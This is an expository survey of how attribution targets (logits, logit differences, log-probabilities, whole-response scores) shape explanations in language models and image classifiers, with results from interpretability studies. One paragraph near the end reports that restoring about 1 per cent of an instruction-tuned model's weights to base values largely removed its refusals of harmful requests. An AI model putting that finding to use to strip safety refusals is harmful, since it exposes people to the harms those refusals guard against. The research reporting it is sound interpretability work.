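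Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested what happens without the factor. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They then checked how many of these documents an attribution method ranked at the top. In one setting, each fact appeared in 50 documents, and the training data also contained irrelevant documents worded like the queries. The simplest method, which compares gradients directly, had the following results:

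| Gradient | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The numbers are the share of the correct documents that the method found. Using log-odds brought out the few tokens that stated the fact, and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens stopped the rest of the document from diluting them. Neither change was enough alone, but together they raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points on average across six methods.

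These facts were artificial, and BM25, a standard search method that only matches words, also did well at finding them. A second test is better evidence for log-odds. Using an existing collection of facts, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured the drop in accuracy. With TRAK, the largest drop was 8 per cent with the usual gradients and 40 per cent with log-odds. With EK-FAC, a method that approximates the curvature more closely, the largest drop rose from 30 to 46 per cent with both changes. Accuracy after retraining doesn't depend on either loss function, so the test doesn't favour log-odds by design. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference here, probably because the evidence was less concentrated. All the queries had single-token answers, and a longer answer would have a different factor of 1 − p for each of its tokens.

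## Choosing the target in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens. Given some text, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. At each step, a user can explain a logit, a difference between logits, a probability or a loss, as with an image classifier.

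The choice is harder than for an image, though. Many tokens may be acceptable next, so there is often no single right answer and no obvious wrong one to compare it with. The model generates a response one token at a time, so the user has to decide whether to explain one token, a phrase or the whole response. Each new token also depends on the tokens already generated, so some of the inputs that receive attributions are themselves outputs.

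Even explaining the top prediction works less well in language models. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) tested attribution methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences from a large text collection. About two thirds of the model's top predictions were newlines and punctuation marks, which it produces by default. These defaults became more likely as the researchers destroyed the context, which would have distorted the results of a deletion test. The researchers therefore kept only sentences where the model predicted a word with a probability of at least 0.1.

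### One token against another

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask why a model predicted "barking" instead of "crying". When they explained a predicted token alone, methods such as gradient times input usually gave the most credit to the token just before it. That preceding token often determines only the grammatical form of the prediction. In a sentence about a dog, for example, the word before the gap may require a verb ending in "-ing". This requirement supports "barking" and "crying" equally, while "dog" favours "barking". Explaining the contrast removes the grammatical evidence that the two words share.

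Yin and Neubig also ran a user study to test whether contrastive explanations help people predict what a model will do. This is more demanding than asking people how confident they feel, because a prediction can be wrong. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) credits them with showing that contrastive attributions differ from single-token attributions and are easier to interpret.

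An earlier paper, *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), uses the target z_is − z_are to explain why BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, prefers "is" to "are". It averages the target's gradient along a path from an uninformative input. The test sentences have a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the farmer that the guards love ___ happy". In the sentences the paper illustrates, the subject supports the correct verb and the second noun counts against it.

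The result for the word "that" was less expected. Its influence reached the verb by the same route through the network as the subject's when the subject was singular, but by a different route when the subject was plural. Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT sometimes treats "that" as a singular pronoun, which is ungrammatical here but favours the right verb. The evidence is a few illustrated sentences, but it shows what a narrow contrast can reveal. Because "is" and "are" differ in little besides number, the explanation concerns almost nothing else.

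### When several tokens are correct

Some prompts have several right answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two digits above 32 make sense. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier research on this task measured the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. For their own attributions, Chen and colleagues instead used the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones.

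Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither target, but the two targets weight the years differently. The average logit counts every valid year equally, even one the model would almost never choose, while the total probability depends mostly on the likely years. The logarithm of the ratio of the two totals would also depend mostly on the likely years, and it would avoid the flat regions of a probability. The same approach could cover synonyms or alternative spellings, but someone would have to list them first.

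### Why research on components uses logit differences

Researchers often want to attribute an output to a model's internal components rather than to its input. A common method is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Measuring that change again requires reducing the output to a single number.

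Much of this work uses the indirect-object task. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Alice". Kevin Wang and four co-authors traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The contrast class is "Bob", so the natural target is the score difference z_Alice − z_Bob. Evidence that a name comes next supports both names, so it cancels in the difference.

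In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) report an average difference of about 3.5 on this task, so the model gives the correct name about 33 times the probability of the other. They measure a patch by the fraction of this difference it removes, and prefer that to counting how often it changes which name scores higher. A patch that lowers the difference from 3.5 to 1 removes 71 per cent of it, although "Alice" still scores higher.

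Logits also suit the structure of these models. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes the logits from that total by a nearly linear step. The components' direct contributions to a logit difference therefore nearly add up, but their effects on a probability do not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.2 to about 1.5 per cent, or from 20 to about 65 per cent.

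Using probability as the target can hide components that work against the right answer. Suppose the model gives that answer a probability of 1 per cent on the altered prompt. A patch that adds 2 to its logit raises the probability to 6.9 per cent, but a patch that subtracts 2 lowers it only to 0.14 per cent. Either patch changes the logit difference by 2. Zhang and Nanda (2023) also warn in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that probability can overlook such negative components.

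Zhang and Nanda found that choosing probability or logit difference as the target can change which part of a prompt seems to matter. They patched groups of five neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts, and compared the effect at the last token of the subject's name with effects elsewhere. When they replaced the subject in the prompt with another, that token's relative effect was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When they added random noise instead, the figures were 1.74 and 0.77. A researcher using probability would be more confident that the model looks up facts at the subject's last token.

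A logit difference rises by the same amount whether a patch raises the right answer's logit or lowers the wrong answer's. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model probably gives the wrong answer a high probability on the altered prompt. A patch that merely disrupts the wrong answer could then look as if it had restored the right one. Checking the two logits separately would show which had happened. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend accuracy, which is in a sense what researchers care about, for confirming a finding rather than for exploring, since it misses partial effects.

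Explaining a single logit is simpler but leaves out competition between tokens. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) trace a token's logit back through the network in one backward pass. They explain the logit rather than the probability because the softmax's gradient vanishes for confident predictions and because any error introduced at the softmax would spread through every earlier layer. They acknowledge that their method therefore misses mechanisms that suppress tokens. The clearest case is an attention head that makes the target more probable by lowering a competitor's logit, leaving the target's own logit unchanged.

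Even so, their scores for the 1,024 attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed fairly well with activation patching on the indirect-object task. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same.

### When there is no wrong answer to subtract

A logit difference needs a contrast token at every position where it is measured, but for ordinary text, researchers often have no particular wrong token in mind. They can use the loss instead, because it needs only the correct next token, which the text supplies. Chen and colleagues, for example, cut the connections from individual components and measured the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, over 7,967 tokens.

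Another option is to measure how far an intervention moves the whole output distribution. If p is the original distribution and q the new one, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it is useful for checking whether a simplified model still behaves like the original. But it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a component helps or hurts the right answer. Its gradient is also zero when q equals p, because it is at its minimum there, so a plain gradient explanation at that point would be blank.

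### Three training losses compared

In most of this work, people choose the target for reasons of principle or convenience. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compared several by experiment. Their method learns a score for each component. At every training step it picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring components, and moves the others towards the values they take on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer b rather than the contrasting answer s. They tried three losses:

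| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | −(z_b − z_s) |
| Cross-entropy | −log p_b |
| Soft accuracy | −p_b / (p_b + p_s) |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the logit difference is generally the best of these. However, one of their two measures favors the logit-difference loss, because it is the average logit difference that remains as they remove components from the model. This measure also has no upper limit. The complete model scores 1 by definition, but removing components that oppose the answer can widen the difference, and the average reached 1.51 and 1.65 on two grammar tasks. Very high values for some sets of components can therefore offset poor values for others.

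The other measure, compactness, is better evidence. It counts how often b still scores higher than s and gives more weight to small sets of components. The soft-accuracy loss is a smoothed version of that count, but the logit difference generally did better here too, possibly because soft accuracy levels off once b is well ahead and so provides little gradient for further training.

### GPT-2's negative logits

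A single logit can be a very poor target even in an unmodified model. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-2's logit for the target token is around −100. The token can still be likely, because the other tokens' logits are also very low and the softmax ignores any offset they all share. But relevance propagation distributes the logit itself, so the relevance scores must sum to about −100 and mostly explain the shared offset.

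This inverted the heatmap. The relevance scores summed to a negative number for 99.5 per cent of the examples. Chen and colleagues then tested AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for language models, by deleting words in order of relevance. Deleting the most relevant words first should lower the target's probability faster than deleting the least relevant first. This happened for only 6 per cent of the sentences, compared with about half expected from a random ranking.

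Subtracting the average of all the logits and explaining z_t − z̄ fixed the problem. With a vocabulary of V tokens, this target gives the token's own logit a weight of 1 − 1/V and each of the others a weight of −1/V. The weights sum to zero, so the offset shared by all the logits cancels. With this target, AttnLRP passed the test on 99 per cent of 300 sentences.

Mean-centring removes only what all the tokens share, so the explanation still includes what a few plausible tokens share. It compares the target with the average token in the vocabulary, which is an implausible continuation of almost any sentence. On the indirect-object task, evidence that a name comes next would count strongly for "Alice" because most tokens aren't names. Chen and colleagues therefore switched to the logit difference for that task.

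They also explained the wrong name, using z_Bob − z_Alice as the target. AttnLRP gave the first "Bob" 43.7 per cent of the total positive credit and the second only 2.1 per cent. A tendency to copy names would not explain this gap alone, because both mentions should then count. The circuit research found that the second mention also triggers heads that suppress the repeated name, which fits the low figure.

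The choice of target matters only if the method's scores depend on it. Chen and colleagues also tried prompts with three different names, and measured how much credit one name received when the target was that name and when it was another. AttnLRP gave it 54.5 per cent in the first case and −4.3 per cent in the second. Information Flow Routes, a method that traces the size of the signals passing through the network, gave it 7.2 per cent in both because its scores don't depend on the target token. Yet this method passed the deletion test on 99 per cent of sentences, so that test can't show whether a method distinguishes one token from another.

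### How much the score changes the ranking

Nguyen measured what happens when the token stays the same and only the score changes. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, which answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. Integrated Gradients explained each answer token's logit, log-probability and probability, and Nguyen compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
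|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The lowest figure is the most surprising, because the log-probability and the probability have proportional gradients at any input, so they differ only in how they weight the points along the path that Integrated Gradients follows.

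Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, and the experts used can change abruptly along the path. In another experiment, Nguyen found that the sum of the attributions differed from the correct total by a median of 56 per cent with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. Keeping the experts fixed reduced the error with 200 steps to 17 per cent. Repeating the comparison of scores with the experts fixed, or on a model without them, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the targets.

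The rankings still carried some information. Deleting tokens in the order of their attributions worked better than a random order for 91 per cent of the answer tokens, and adding them back worked better for 78 per cent. The size of the numerical error was only weakly related to these results.

### Explaining a whole response

People who use a language model usually care about its answer rather than one token of it. The standard target for a longer text y is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

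F(x; y) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt and y_<t is the part of the response before token t. The sum is the log probability that the model produces the whole response when it samples from its own probabilities. Subtracting the same sum for another response gives a contrast between the two responses.

An invented example shows why the sum matters. Suppose a model answers "New York" when asked where the Statue of Liberty stands, and we then mask the word "Liberty" in the question:

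| Target | Probability with "Liberty" | Probability without | Change in log-probability due to "Liberty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| "York", after "New" | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| "New York" | 0.588 | 0.027 | 3.08 |

"Liberty" hardly mattered when the target was "York" alone, because "New" already makes "York" likely. The sum also includes the earlier prediction of "New", which depended almost entirely on "Liberty".

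In *DELTATRACE*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this target for models that reason at length before answering. They score the same stored response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked, then divide the difference in F among those tokens. Ordinary gradients wouldn't add up to this difference, so at each operation they use the slope of the straight line between the operation's values in the two runs. This slope can be nonzero even where the gradient is zero.

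The resulting scores can be positive or negative, and users can add them up over a sentence or a passage. In one illustration, the context mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the question asks about the author of the play. Liang and colleagues argue that an attribution should credit the phrase that selects the role as well as the names that supply the candidates.

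They compared the method with six others on 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning problems, using Qwen3-8B. In one deletion test, the new method had the best average on ten of the sets. FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses, did better on the three sets that ask about several keys at once, but not on the three that ask for several values of one key. The deletion test scores the same stored response that the method explains, so the test is matched to the method's target. In a more independent test, they hid key facts among distracting text and checked whether the attributions identified them. The new method found 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the evidence than FlashTrace.

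When the target is a sum over a whole response, the explanation may mostly concern the reasoning, which usually contains many more tokens than the final answer. Uncertain tokens also count for more than confident ones, because the gradient of each log-probability contains the factor 1 − p. The method allows a user to restrict the sum to the answer's tokens, but the reasoning then stays fixed. If the prompt determined the reasoning and the reasoning determined the answer, the prompt would receive too little credit, as "Liberty" did for "York".

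### What stays fixed and what can receive credit

Even for the same target token, the explanation depends on whether the attribution can include the model's earlier output. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the attribution can include every earlier token, the attribution for "noir" falls mostly on "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If it can include only the prompt, it falls on "black". Both attributions correctly describe the prediction of "noir", but only the second helps someone who wants to know which English word "noir" translates.

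Software holds the earlier output fixed by including it in the model's input but not varying it when computing attributions. With Integrated Gradients, the baseline contains the real embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) at those positions. The earlier tokens therefore get attributions of exactly zero, although they still influence the prediction.

In the question-answering experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the attribution, by absolute size, when they were eligible to receive it. The question received 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The other 36 per cent went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker at the start of the text, which attracts attention without carrying content. Holding the earlier output fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, and their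 top five tokens overlapped by 56 per cent.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading a next-token attribution as if it described the influence of the prompt. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and the attribution for the invented word falls mostly on the summary so far. A misleading passage in the document could still have started the summary in the wrong direction several words earlier. A developer who misreads the attribution might conclude that the document had nothing to do with the mistake and try to change how the model generates text.

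Nguyen's remedy includes restricting credit to the document, but that isn't enough if the target is still a single word. With the earlier words of the summary held fixed, the attribution shows only what the document contributed to that word. The "New York" example suggests making the whole false statement the target, so that the attribution also explains the words leading up to the invented one.

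The same choices apply to testing the explanation. Nguyen recommends changing only the tokens that were eligible for credit, then scoring the original response again. Letting the model write a new response would show what it would have written instead, which is a different question.

Language models that don't write from left to right offer other targets. Diffusion language models start with masked or noisy text and refine it over many stages. If one answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, a user could attribute the final answer to the words of the prompt or to the stages of refinement. To find which stage fixed the answer, the user can disturb each stage in turn and measure how much the log-probability of the final answer changes.

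### Targets in current tools

Tools for language models often choose these settings for the user. Nguyen writes that Inseq (a toolkit for text generation) and Captum's interface for language models typically explain the log-probability of a single next token and let the earlier output receive credit. ContextCite instead explains the probability of the whole response and gives credit only to sources in the context. Inseq and ContextCite can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

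Jacobian Scopes, a set of gradient methods that Nguyen also describes, has separate versions for explaining a particular logit, the full predicted distribution and the model's confidence. The three versions otherwise use the same algorithm.

Tools that draw a graph of a model's components need a starting point to trace back from. Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, starts from one token's mean-centred logit by default, but it can also start from a difference between two tokens or two groups of tokens, or from an internal component. On the indirect-object task, Chen and colleagues started from the heads that copy the correct name into the output and asked which other heads influenced where those heads attend. The heads that suppress the repeated name typically ranked first, which agrees with the earlier patching research.

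The target can also be another model's score for a complete response. Arora and colleagues wanted to find which changes to the base model's weights make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. No single token stands for a refusal, so they had the model write whole responses and used a separate judge model's scores as the target. The judge's score has no usable gradient with respect to the weights, so they used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely.

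Restoring the highest-ranked 1 per cent of weights to their base values raised the model's score for complying with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0 on one test. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell only from 81.0 to 79.5, so these weights mattered much more for refusing than for solving problems. This explains a tendency across many prompts, but not why the model refused a particular request.

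## Checking whether a mistaken prediction had reasonable grounds

A classifier can make a mistake for a reason a person would accept, such as a second object in the photograph, or for a bad reason, such as the weather in the background. Two influential papers from 2016 used attributions to argue that some wrong predictions are more reasonable than they look.

### Two early claims

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, explains the predictions of Google's Inception network for a photograph of an acoustic guitar and a labrador. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "labrador" 0.21. For each class, the paper shows the patches of the image that counted in its favour and greys out the rest. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin say the guitar's fretboard caused the wrong top prediction. They argue that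 such an explanation increases trust in the network even when its top prediction is wrong, because it shows that the network is "not acting in an unreasonable manner".

The claim rests on this one image, and the fretboard is weaker evidence than it seems, because acoustic guitars have fretboards too. The network gave "electric guitar" only 1.33 times the probability of "acoustic guitar", and Ribeiro and colleagues explained each class's probability separately, not this ratio. A fretboard could raise the probabilities of both guitars and lower the labrador's without changing the ratio between the guitars.

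Selvaraju and colleagues took images that VGG-16 had misclassified and made attribution maps for both the predicted class and the correct one. They show four examples, and in two of them the correct class wasn't in the top five. They conclude that some failures come from ambiguities in ImageNet's classes, and that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations".

They don't report how many mistakes they inspected, or how many of those looked reasonable. VGG-16's error rate implies about 15,000 mistakes on the 50,000 validation images, so four examples can show that reasonable mistakes exist but not that they are common.

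The maps come from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so only the coarse location depends on the class. In the fine detail, a viewer may notice a resemblance that the network never used.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a classifier that had bad grounds for its predictions. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

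They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 said it might be using snow or the background. After seeing LIME explanations of the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

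This experiment is better evidence than the guitar photograph, because the experimenters knew how the classifier worked and could check the students' answers. But the case was easy, because snow lies outside the animal, so even a coarse explanation can separate them, and nearly half the students had already suspected the snow. Also, no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

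### Two meanings of a reasonable mistake

People can also call a mistake reasonable without knowing its grounds. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, judge a mistake by how close the predicted class is in meaning to the true one. For a dataset with ten classes, they showed 50 online workers sample images of each class and asked how reasonable it would be to mistake that class for each of the other nine. For larger datasets, they suggest measuring the distance between classes in WordNet.

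Judged by closeness in WordNet, calling a husky a wolf is a reasonable mistake, even though the classifier made it because of the snow. Calling a syringe a screwdriver is unreasonable, even though a shaft and a grip are fair evidence of a screwdriver. Closeness in meaning matters for avoiding mistakes that surprise users, but the evidence the classifier used matters more for predicting its next mistake, since a classifier that relies on snow will also fail on wolves in summer.

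Whether a prediction has good grounds depends on which photographs we consider. In the 20 training photographs, snow was a perfect sign of a wolf, so the classifier learned what its data supported. Its users need to know whether snow is good evidence in the photographs they will give it.

In the toy classifier, the grip adds 2 to the difference between the screwdriver and syringe logits, which multiplies the odds of screwdriver against syringe by e², or about 7.4. We can check this weight by comparing photographs that are alike except for such a grip. If the ratio of screwdrivers to syringes is about 7.4 times as high among those with the grip, the classifier weighted the grip correctly, and its mistake was reasonable because this syringe was unusual. If the ratio is only twice as high, the classifier relied on a relevant part but gave it too much weight, which we can't tell from a heatmap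 alone. The grip should then have added only log 2, or about 0.69, so the barrel's 1.5 would have outweighed it and the prediction would have been correct.

### Diagnosing a single mistake

Someone who knows the true label can make attribution maps for the predicted class, the true class and the difference between their logits. The maps should share one colour scale and keep negative values, with each class's score shown beside them. A sensible map for the true class doesn't mean that its score was close to the highest, as the altered "airliner" photograph showed.

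The table lists five kinds of mistake, what the attributions would typically show for each, and what a person then has to check in the photograph.

| Kind of mistake | Typical attributions | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or mislabelled image | Sensible evidence for the predicted class | Is the prediction also correct? |
| Second object in view | The two classes' maps highlight different objects | Is the predicted object really there? |
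| Right object, misread details | Both maps highlight one object, and the difference highlights certain details | Do those details resemble the predicted class? |
| Irrelevant cue | The difference highlights something unrelated to the predicted class | Would the cue be good evidence in other photographs? |
| Missed evidence | A telling part adds little to the true class | Is that part clearly visible? |

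For the toy photograph, attributing the difference between the screwdriver and syringe logits gives 0 for the shaft, 2 for the grip and −1.5 for the barrel. The classifier did respond to the barrel, which was evidence for the correct class, but the grip outweighed it by 0.5.

Three kinds of mistake would give identical attributions here, so telling which one occurred requires looking at the photograph. If the grip is the syringe's own finger grip, the classifier misread a detail of the right object. If it belongs to a real screwdriver lying beside the syringe, the classifier responded to a second object. If the "grip" is a gloved hand, and hands often hold screwdrivers in the training photographs, the classifier relied on an irrelevant cue.

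Suppose the classifier had missed the evidence in the barrel, so that the barrel added only 0.1 to the syringe logit. The probabilities would be 0.86 for screwdriver and 0.13 for syringe, and the syringe map would show almost nothing except the shaft. A developer who explained only the predicted class couldn't tell this classifier from the original, because the screwdriver attributions are 3, 2 and 0 in both.

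The weighted contrast can replace the simple difference when several classes are likely. Eriksson and colleagues recommend it for investigating misclassified images, and compare the top three classes for several photographs of birds. In one photograph, the evidence for the top class was concentrated on a few spots of background. This suggests that the network was using something other than the bird, though they didn't test this by altering the background.

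### How common each kind is

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that a large vision transformer made on 20,000 ImageNet validation images. An earlier panel had listed all the acceptable labels for each image, so naming a second object on the list counted as correct. Five reviewers examined the remaining 676 apparent mistakes and sorted the real ones into four categories. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

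| Reviewers' finding | Images | Share | Closest kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct or unclear, or label faulty | 298 | 44% | Ambiguous or mislabelled image |
| Confusion of two similar classes | 242 | 36% | Misread details |
| Object that ImageNet has no class for, similar to the predicted class | 54 | 8% | Second object or misread details |
| Predicted object absent or quite unlike the true one | 52 | 8% | Irrelevant cue |
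| Untypical example of the true class | 30 | 4% | Misread details or missed evidence |

The third group includes a photograph labeled "syringe" that the network classified as "hamster". It contains a chinchilla, which is not an ImageNet class. A map of the hamster score would presumably highlight the chinchilla, and most people would easily forgive the mistake.

By these counts, a randomly chosen mistake is likely to be excusable, even without a heatmap to explain it. The reviewers called 155 of the original 676 mistakes (23 per cent) "major", meaning that a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong. The mix may be different for an older network such as VGG-16, although it was similar for a second, more accurate model that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed. If most mistakes are excusable, finding a few with reasonable explanations isn't surprising.

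The reviewers sorted the mistakes by looking at photographs and labels, without using attributions, so their judgement that a background misled the network is partly a guess. For example, the network mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel, and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels that were also upright and outdoors. That makes the setting a likely cause but doesn't prove it. The reviewers had no category for missed evidence, because a photograph doesn't show which parts of it the network ignored.

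In the review, the 378 real mistakes involved 481 confused pairs of classes, and no pair occurred more than five times. A list of a network's common confusions would therefore often lack the right contrast class, which the true label always provides.

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, give examples that may involve missed evidence. They looked for visual features whose presence or absence is associated with a high error rate. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 31 per cent of purses. It misclassified 42 per cent of those in which a feature that seems to represent the buckle was weak, and these images accounted for 64 per cent of its mistakes on purses. They call such a feature overemphasised because it belongs to the class but the network often fails without it. The markings on syringes are another example.

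These results are correlations, and the features came from a second network, so the first network may not use them in the same way. But they suggest why looking at one mistake can be misleading. If a network misclassifies a purse because it has no buckle, no heatmap can highlight the missing buckle, and we can see the cause only by comparing the purse with others.

### What a heatmap leaves open

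A heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not what the network detected there, which was also Rudin's objection to the husky and flute maps. For example, the snow classifier responded to light backgrounds as well as snow, and a highlighted patch of snow is consistent with either. Text is less ambiguous because highlighting a word identifies it exactly, though it doesn't show how the model interprets the word. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, they found that it relied on the word "Posting" from the message headers.

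Singla and colleagues ran into this problem with a feature that responded to photographs of monkeys. The heatmaps highlighted the body in one image, the tail in another and the face in a third. The researchers then altered the photographs to make the feature respond as strongly as possible. The changes exaggerated the monkeys' limbs and tails against a green background, which suggested what the feature detects.

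A plausible map may also misrepresent the network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced a network's trained weights with newly initialized ones and found that several modified forms of backpropagation produced maps that didn't depend on the upper layers. Such a map can't explain how those layers chose between two classes, even if it fits the photograph well.

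They also gave 10 per cent of a network's training photographs of birds and dogs the wrong label, then compared its heatmaps for these photographs with those from a network trained on the right labels. For every method, the two sets were very similar, with average similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. A heatmap is therefore unlikely to show that a faulty training label caused a mistake. Part of the similarity may come from the display, since their gradient maps used absolute values, which make evidence for a bird look the same as evidence against one.

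Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on irrelevant cues they had planted. The explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing a cue the user didn't know about, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes highlighted a cue that the network didn't use. A developer who looked only at heatmaps could therefore miss a cue the network relies on, or try to fix a problem it doesn't have.

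*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. The two positions are partly compatible, because explanations of a faulty model can differ measurably from those of a sound one without a person noticing the difference in a single heatmap.

### How people read explanations of wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 online studies with 950 participants to find out whether visual explanations help people recognise mistakes. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to pick the correct class and the class the model had predicted. The explanations didn't carry class names, so that participants couldn't rely on their own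 knowledge. The results for Grad-CAM were:

| Participants | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the predicted class out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the model was wrong, most participants still believed its prediction, and they picked the correct class about 25 per cent of the time, as they would by guessing. For birds, though, they identified the class the model had predicted more than half the time. The maps gave some indication of which class the model had predicted, but not of whether the prediction was correct.

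Kim and colleagues take the first row as evidence that explanations lead people to trust wrong predictions. But they had no comparison group that saw predictions without explanations, because the class was unnamed and participants would have had nothing to judge. So the studies show that people accept many wrong predictions that come with an explanation, but not whether explanations made them more trusting. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people give inconsistently. This objection applies less to the multiple-choice task.

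Hiding the class names also makes the task unlike a real diagnosis, because a person can't decide whether a grip is good evidence for "screwdriver" without knowing that the map is about screwdrivers. Participants also saw a separate map for each class, which can hide the contrast when classes share evidence. In the study by Xie and colleagues, people matched contrastive maps to their labels much more accurately than separate maps, but their task did not include finding mistakes. Maps of score differences between named classes might still help more.

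Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, did include a comparison group. They gave 150 online workers misclassified images with the correct labels and asked them to choose the wrong label the model had given. Some workers also saw visual explanations, which reduced average accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. This is more direct evidence against the idea that a heatmap makes a mistake understandable, since people who understood the mistake should have been better at guessing the wrong label.

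Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of attribution, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
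| Trained on misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. The testers firmly rejected the model that had learned wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Most noticed that the attributions for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted unexpected places, but some still recommended the model. This model's median rating was the same as the normal model's when the attributions came from Integrated Gradients.

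Explanations have been more helpful when people used them to compare two models. Ribeiro and colleagues had two classifiers for the messages about religion. On the original test data, the first was 94.0 per cent accurate and the second 88.6. On new web pages, the first was 57.3 per cent accurate and the second 69.0, because the first relied on headers and names that the pages didn't contain. Most online workers who saw explanations from both picked the second, though they would have picked the first if they had gone by the original test. Each worker saw several explanations from each classifier, so they could see a fault more than once, which is easier to judge than one odd heatmap.

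### Confirming a diagnosis

The best way to confirm a diagnosis is to change the supposed cause and run the classifier again. In the toy example, removing the grip corrects the prediction, while removing the shaft doesn't change it. The second edit is a control, showing that removing a large part isn't always enough to change the prediction.

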